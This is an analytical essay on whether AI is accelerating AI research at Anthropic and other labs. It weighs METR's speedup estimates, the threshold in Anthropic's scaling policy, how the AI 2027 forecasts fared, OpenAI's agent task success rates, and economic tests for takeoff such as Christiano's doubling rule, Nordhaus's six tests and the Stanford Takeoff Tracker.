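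Anthropic's more formal surveys have had problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about model use. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

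Counts of code don't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, argued that this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The reasoning is that code is one of several inputs to research, so output rises by less than the amount of code does. For example, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles the output.

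Kwa gets a result above 2 from every model he tries, but in all of them he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI systems can write long programs where short ones would do, and people may now write code they would have skipped when it took more effort. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. The line count is good evidence that work at Anthropic changed a great deal, but it doesn't reliably measure how much faster the research goes.

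### From faster researchers to faster progress

How much would AI have to help researchers to double the speed of progress? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Ajeya Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She starts from a common way of describing a model's capability:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

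Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their growth rates add. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, the total is two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithmic efficiency must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had initially supplied two thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

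Progress in algorithms in turn depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labor, and Cotra gives the two equal weight:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the speed requires four times as much labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, leaving harder ones to find. Cotra therefore raises the labor requirement to perhaps tenfold today, which she finds surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure that staff reported.

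Cotra's figure of ten depends heavily on the square root, which makes the match less impressive. A 2.5-fold speedup in algorithms would take a 3.7-fold increase in labor if labor mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but a 21-fold increase if the exponent were 0.3. The calculation also assumes that AI doubled the speed of progress, so it can't be evidence that AI did so. It shows that the doubling and the staff reports could both be true.

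The same equations are more useful in reverse, because they show how little an exaggerated report would matter. The next table is calculated from what staff said, on the assumption that algorithms and training compute each accounted for half of the earlier growth. The calculation leaves out the fact that improvements become harder to find, so the speeds in the table are probably somewhat too high.

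| Model that staff were using | Reported productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

If staff overstated the latest gain by a factor of two, overall progress would still be 1.7 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast if they overstated it by a factor of four. So even if the figure of 12 is greatly inflated, AI could still be speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably.

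The table also supports METR's view of the timing. Even if staff reports were accurate, AI could have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast in early 2026, when staff were using Opus 4.6. AI could not have been responsible for most of a doubling then, but it could have been by October.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI is speeding up AI research, better models will speed it up further. That doesn't guarantee runaway progress, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a new paper on how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

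Cotra's equation gives a simple version of the problem. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles the effective amount of research labor. The search for improvements then goes √2, or 1.41, times as fast. If each doubling also requires 1.3 times as much searching as the one before, it will take 1.3/1.41, or 92 percent, as long. An endless series of these doublings would take only about 12 times as long as the first. In reality something would stop it, such as a shortage of chips or a limit to how efficient an algorithm can be, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

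If the next doubling requires 1.6 times as much searching, it takes 13 percent longer than the last one, and the feedback fades. Progress would still be faster than without AI, and it would continue as long as the company kept adding people and computing power. The feedback would lead to an explosion if the figure were 1.3 instead of 1.6, and nobody has measured it well.

METR's ratio of 1.9 doesn't show whether the feedback loop is about to run away or fade, because it is an average over one year and can be the same in both cases. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view, though the bottlenecks matter more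 for future progress than the past year's growth rate does.

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, and thezvi writes that naive extrapolation may put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive, as both say, because it assumes the feedback is strong enough to produce these results. But the published evidence doesn't rule out feedback that strong, and a risk can be worth taking seriously even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

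Another way to track the feedback is to record how much of the research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead internal research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

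The index has a clear advantage over a staff poll because it concerns particular pieces of work. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and about half a year of data is a short basis for a forecast of more than a year. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. AI could do a quarter of a laboratory's tasks and save very little time if people had already been doing them quickly, or if everyone still had to wait for the same experiments to finish. Staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

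### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

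Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central judgment is that progress is about twice as fast, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. The policy requires only that this attribution be plausible, so her conclusion doesn't depend on METR's 80 percent figure being exactly right.

The objections are mostly about the wording. The published estimate is 1.9, slightly below 2, and its interval includes values as low as 1.5. METR also compares the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic progressed unusually quickly during some part of that period, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's. If AI was already helping by 2025, the ratio should be higher. And if the policy requires AI alone to double the rate, attributing 80 percent of the acceleration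 to AI gives a ratio of only about 1.7.

Cotra's reading seems more natural, because the policy is meant to give warning and includes speedups that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed. A company that measures 1.9 while its models are still improving would need a good reason not to expect 2. However, this is a judgment about how to apply a rule under uncertainty, and the index can't settle it.

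Anthropic has been more cautious, at least in public. In its August risk report, which covers the period to July 15, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of a speedup just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

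The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but readers of the public version learned only that the factor was below 2, not how close it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

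Anthropic's public position had changed by early November. According to Cotra, the company wrote in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its incentives are mixed, since investors might welcome signs of rapid progress, but crossing the threshold would bring more scrutiny. McCandlish responded on the day the assessment came out, in the statement that ETV Bharat published. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis of the pace of progress and of where it stands in relation to the policy.

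## Dated forecasts compared with what happened

METR's assessment covers one company over one past year. A takeoff forecast is about future years, but people can start testing it early if the forecaster specifies what should happen along the way and when.

### Two ways to date a takeoff

In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff as the time from when AI could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, his model gives a takeoff of about three years, with superintelligence up to a year later.

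The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute the second AI needs than the first. Davidson's estimates range from ten times to a billion times as much, with the most weight around ten thousand times. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes four years, and finishing in three requires more than twentyfold growth a year. The extra growth comes from investors spending more once AI impresses them and from AI helping with the research.

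Anyone can track investment long before takeoff ends, and one of Davidson's guesses about it soon looked wrong. He expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, which a post on Astral Codex Ten called far too late within months of the report. The thresholds are much harder to observe, because "could do" refers to ability, whether or not any company has prepared the AI for the job. A system with the ability to do plumbing, for example, can't do any until someone connects it to a robot. The same post describes current AI as far from the 20 percent threshold, but its author later admits that AI may already have reached it. Unless people agree on when AI reached that threshold, a three-year forecast starting from it has no clear end date.

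*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, uses calendar dates. It follows a fictional leading AI company called OpenBrain. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

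The scenario also gives a research speedup for its milestones. A speedup of 2 means OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress in six months. The company reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, 3 with its next model, Agent-2, and 10 by mid-2027. Outsiders can compare these numbers with the speed of research at a real company well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Early successes are weak evidence for the later part of the scenario, though, because someone who expects no takeoff at all could have made many of the same predictions for 2025. A commenter quoted in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025* found most of the predictions up to the end of 2026 unsurprising, and disagreed only from the point where Agent-2 triples the pace of research.

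### Grading the first year

The scenario's authors graded those predictions themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time the change really took

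OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, after two months, but OpenAI reached that value in October, after six. That is a pace of 2/6, or about a third of the scenario's speed. If a quantity hasn't reached its target yet, the grader can look up when the scenario had it at its present value. For example, if a quantity after nine months is where the scenario had it after six, the pace is 6/9, or about 0.67.

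| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It got between 58 and 66 percent by averaging over categories of prediction in different ways. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The project reasonably prefers the lower figure because it is more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve than about how much there will be. But a grader who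 chose the median would have concluded that progress was only slightly behind the scenario.

How accurate the time-horizon forecast was depends on which version is used. The 80 percent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

The speedup of research was behind schedule mainly because the AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of the starting point. After AI 2027 came out, METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for the start of the year. The group suggests that the grade is arguably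 too harsh, since there was real progress during 2025, but from a lower base.

Other forecasters also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes AI Digest's survey of expectations for 2025. Respondents predicted a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81 percent. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. A grader would have judged progress to be slower than expected from the SWE-bench score, but faster than expected from revenue.

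### A late break and a missing one

A pace of 65 percent makes the takeoff in AI 2027 later and longer, but does not rule out a break. AI 2027 ends with superintelligence around the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the same events take 51 months and finish in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which moves the end to mid-2030.

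The grade can be misleading. Suppose a scenario has an index rising by 1 point a month for 20 months and by 4 points a month after that. In one case, everything happens at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so the faster growth starts in month 31. In another, the index rises by 1 point a month forever.

| Month | Scenario | Late break | Pace | No break | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 10 | 1.00 |
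| 20 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 60 | 19.5 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 100 | 44 | 0.65 | 40 | 0.63 |

The world with no break gets a perfect grade for 20 months, while the world with a break looks badly behind throughout. By month 40 their grades are nearly equal, although one index is rising 2.6 times as fast as the other. A grader testing for a break therefore has to compare the slopes before and after it. AI 2027 puts most of its acceleration in 2027, so grading its predictions for 2025 could hardly have tested that part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

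### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The group's forecasts moved to earlier dates during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Measurements had led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he changed his judgment of what those measurements mean and cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

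The forecasts changed most after METR's report on Anthropic. METR's central figures imply that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this will have arrived roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

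The figure of 1.7 can be ahead of a scenario that has 1.9 at the end of 2026, probably because the scenario's figure covers only algorithms, while 1.7 covers all progress, including gains from more training compute. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, as in Cotra's example, algorithms must now be improving about 2.4 times as fast as before, which is between the scenario's 1.9 and the tripling that Agent-2 brings.

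But METR's range for overall progress runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If we again assume that AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, algorithms are improving 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast as before. The lower figure would put Anthropic behind AI 2027, so "five months ahead" is a central guess in a very wide range. AI's share of the increase is also in dispute. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

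The result also depends on the company. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17 percent above Epoch AI's industry-wide rate of 14 points a year. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, and the industry's rate had already risen in 2024. Still, grading AI 2027 with OpenAI's index would show much less acceleration than grading it with Anthropic's.

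The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the group's update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also argues that people shouldn't have needed METR's report to change their minds, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, which suggests that the report was still news to at least some well-informed forecasters.

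### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence that AI is not ahead of schedule comes from the work that AI companies give their own agents. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had succeeded. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it is hard to know what would have counted as missing the goal.

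OpenAI published more useful numbers on November 18, in a second report with the same main title. It estimated how often agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those involving launching one, and 25 percent of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

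Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix changed during the year. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are writing code for running models. At the success rates above, agents complete 36 percent of them. If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, agents complete 52 percent without having improved. Conversely, researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

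Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini Argon, but for only one period, so it can't show a trend.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Naam used these data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, and got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some tasks were probably ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools. He compared both figures with estimates from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the task length doubles with every five points on the index. The index-based estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

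Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring human time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that METR would count as two hours could count as 12 minutes at OpenAI. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten still leaves substantial gaps of three to four times.

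Another part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. METR's 80 percent estimate for an early Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The index-based estimate of nine hours is for newer models and assumes that the old relation between the ECI and time horizons still holds. The 12-fold ratio is probably too low, because OpenAI's agents in October should have been better than the models METR tested in the spring. But it shows that the 33-fold gap arises partly from comparing two estimates when only one uses observed work.

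Naam's adjustment also matters, but it can't close the gap. A rough check is to fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's October data, treating the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Without adjustment, the curve gives an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. This matches Naam's adjusted figure partly by luck, since two points are very little data for fitting a curve. Removing impossible tasks raises the horizon to 26 minutes if one task in ten was impossible, and to 44 minutes if one in five was. All three estimates are far below nine hours.

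The calculation also shows a problem with using an 80 percent threshold for real work. If a quarter of tasks are too vague to finish without asking someone, neither an agent nor a human researcher can reach 80 percent at any task length, however capable they are. A fair comparison would need to include how often people finish the same tasks without help.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends even more on the threshold. The same rough curves give these horizons for OpenAI's agents:

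| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023. The horizon at 80 percent success barely grew, because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. The 80 percent figures are also less reliable than the 50 percent figures because they require a long extrapolation below two hours. Naam is probably right that agents are far less dependable at real research than on benchmarks, but the evidence that they are improving much more slowly at real research is weaker.

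Unreliable agents can still speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes setting up a three-hour task and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time, she saves about an hour on average, and she can run several agents at once. If checking takes two hours, however, she loses time on average. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents are useful for more than 16-minute jobs.

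The forecasters had already conceded part of Naam's argument. He acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had both warned that benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Short horizons on real tasks therefore don't directly refute their current forecast, but they do count against the original one in *AI 2027*. Its timelines model implied an 80 percent horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026, and even the index-based estimate is only nine hours.

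METR has also started to test messier work. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In AI 2027, Agent-2 decides what to study next as well as a 25th-percentile scientist at the leading company. METR's results suggest that public models were not close to that level in November 2026, shortly before the scenario's Agent-2 was due.

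## Looking for a break in economic growth

If AI transforms the economy, total output should eventually grow much faster, and statistical agencies already measure output. Christiano used output to define takeoff speed in a 2018 essay. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts also quotes a companion condition, that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

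To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by 19 percent a year. It normally grows by about 3 percent, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in its history.

### Four years before one

Suppose output follows a hyperbola:

output = C / (T − t)

Here t is the date, C is a constant, and T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. Output doubles every time the time left until T halves. With eight years left, the next three doublings take four years, two years, and one year. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff is slow.

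Suppose growth stays at 3 percent a year, which doubles output about every 23 years, until some breakthrough doubles output in a single year. Output rises by only 13 percent in the four years before the breakthrough, so this takeoff is fast.

The rule separates these cases only if "before" means that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. If the four-year interval only had to end first, even the abrupt takeoff would count as slow, because a four-year interval containing most of the jump would complete a doubling about seven weeks before the jump year ended.

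A takeoff can also be fast by this rule when AI itself improves steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI's part hardly affects the total until it is about to dominate. In this invented example, AI's part grows tenfold every year and the rest grows by 3 percent:

| Year | AI's part | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
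|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 0.1 | 103.0 | 103.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 106.1 | 107.1 | 4% |
| 3 | 10 | 109.3 | 119.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 100 | 112.6 | 212.6 | 78% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 115.9 | 1,115.9 | 425% |

The first one-year doubling begins shortly after year 3, when output is only about 26 percent higher than it was four years earlier. This takeoff is therefore fast, even though AI's part grew at a constant rate. If that part had tripled each year instead, the takeoff would have been slow, because tripling is just below the dividing line of about 3.2 times a year.

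Neither doubling had happened by late 2026, so nobody could yet use the rule to classify the takeoff. The rule can still test a combination of beliefs. Someone who expects a slow takeoff, with the first one-year doubling beginning in January 2032, must also expect a four-year doubling to begin by January 2028. If output grows only 4 percent a year in 2028 and 2029, it would have to grow 36 percent a year in 2030 and 2031 to double on time. Well before 2032, this person would probably have to either move the date or give up on a slow takeoff.

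Even some dramatic forecasts don't include a four-year doubling. In an October 2026 lecture, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed an extreme scenario from the company's economists. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that in this scenario American GDP rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43 percent in four years, or 9.4 percent a year. If the figures are adjusted for inflation, the economy would double in roughly eight years at that rate. This would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is half the growth rate that Christiano's four-year doubling requires.

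### Whether output moves too late

Kokotajlo, who coauthored AI 2027, cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that it could easily come before economic growth picks up, so he thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. Growth lags behind new AI abilities because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Automating ordinary jobs also requires AI that costs less than the workers. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would do little for growth, but a political faction might find it well worth the money. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case it could have great strategic effects but almost no commercial ones.

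His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output had barely departed from its earlier trend.

One reply is that growth had already sped up in the leading countries. Britain's population, a rough stand-in for its output at the time, grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. World population grew by 0.09 and 0.18 percent a year in the same periods. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

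Christiano favors output as a measure because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. He expects AI that could raise growth to 50 percent a year to arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100 percent. If so, the economy should be changing visibly before the most powerful systems exist. But this assumes that people deploy the weaker systems widely as they arrive, which Kokotajlo doubts.

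Kokotajlo calls his scenarios plausible, not conclusive, and the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. Christiano's rule still works as a definition of an economic takeoff, but Kokotajlo's objection means that ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that people still have plenty of time to deal with the risks.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Christiano's rule can't classify anything until growth is enormous. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that might appear decades earlier. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) defines the singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly. The numbers and tests below come from an earlier version, Nordhaus (2017), which counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. At that rate output doubles in 3.8 years, so his threshold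 is almost the same as Christiano's four-year doubling.

Nordhaus starts from a standard equation for growth:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Effective capital is the amount of capital adjusted for its productivity, and α is capital's share of national income. If α stays constant and the technology improves at a steady rate, output growth settles at a constant rate, however capable the computers are.

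The outcome depends on how easily producers can replace other inputs with information, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, cheap computing soon stops mattering much, because production still needs workers, energy and materials, and spending shifts toward those. If it is above 1, producers switch to information capital so heavily that its share of income rises toward 100 percent. Output then comes almost entirely from capital, people can turn output into more capital, and each year's capital is more productive than the last, so growth accelerates without limit.

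In one simulation, Nordhaus holds labor constant, lets capital's productivity improve by 10 percent a year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that the rate of innovation in the model never changes. Wages are also growing by 200 percent a year in year 80, even as workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

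Nordhaus drew six tests from this model and applied them to American data:

| Test | Why a singularity would produce it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Without it, labor limits growth | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Output grows ever faster than labor | Negative, with growth of 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Rising capital share of income | Capital replaces labor | Weakly positive |
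| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Information capital piles up quickly | Negative, since the ratio fell slowly |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Producers shift to the input that improves fastest | Weakly positive |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology | Uncounted improvements in computing would help the industries that use it | Negative through 2014 |

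The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of technology. If a hospital buys software that is far better than the statistics show, the hospital's output should rise by more than its measured inputs can explain. Statisticians who missed the improvement in the software could still see it in the hospital's productivity. The argument doesn't cover improvements that go straight to consumers, such as better phones.

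Nordhaus also checked consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, those industries would come to dominate the economy and raise its average growth. He found that spending had shifted slightly away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then estimated how far away a singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. For information capital, he estimated more than a century. The published article kept the conclusion that the singularity was not near.

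The date assumes that a straight line will continue, although the theory under test predicts acceleration. It also depends on an elasticity that nobody knows well. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio of capital income to labor income has to increase sixfold. That takes nearly 8,000 times as much effective capital per worker if the elasticity is 1.25, but 36 times as much if it is 2. If AI makes it much easier to replace workers, the elasticity will rise, and data from before then will give the wrong answer.

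A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, similarly objects that Nordhaus combines a fairly small amount of short-term data with strong assumptions about how technology will affect production. The commenter still took weak productivity growth as some evidence against a singularity soon, which seems fair. The two positive results are less informative. Nordhaus says the reasons for the rise in capital's share are unclear, and some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement error.

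### How the Takeoff Tracker works

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Takeoff Tracker, a set of twelve US indicators that it updates monthly. In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the lab explains that it kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped substitutability and uncounted productivity growth because they are hard to measure regularly, though it plans to add the latter.

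The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it isn't clear which way the ratio should move. It may rise at first if capital builds up before automation raises output, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more. Theorists also disagree about interest rates. Stanford's researchers expect AI-driven growth to raise them, partly because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In Nordhaus's 2017 paper, real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. An indicator can hardly confirm a takeoff if two reasonable models of takeoff predict that it will move in opposite directions.

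For each indicator, the researchers first arrange the data so that an increase points toward takeoff. They convert shares with the logit function, ln(share / (1 − share)), because a share can't go above 100 percent but its logit can rise forever. They then fit a trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997:

value = a + b × time + u

The last term, u, is the distance from the trend, and it depends partly on its own recent values. Economic data are autocorrelated, meaning a quarter above the trend is usually followed by another. An analyst who ignored this would count one long boom as many separate surprises.

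Next, the researchers use the fitted equation to simulate an alternative history, refit the equation to it, and simulate what might have happened after 2019. They repeat this many times. Refitting matters because two decades of data can't determine the trend exactly, and the range of simulated outcomes should reflect that uncertainty.

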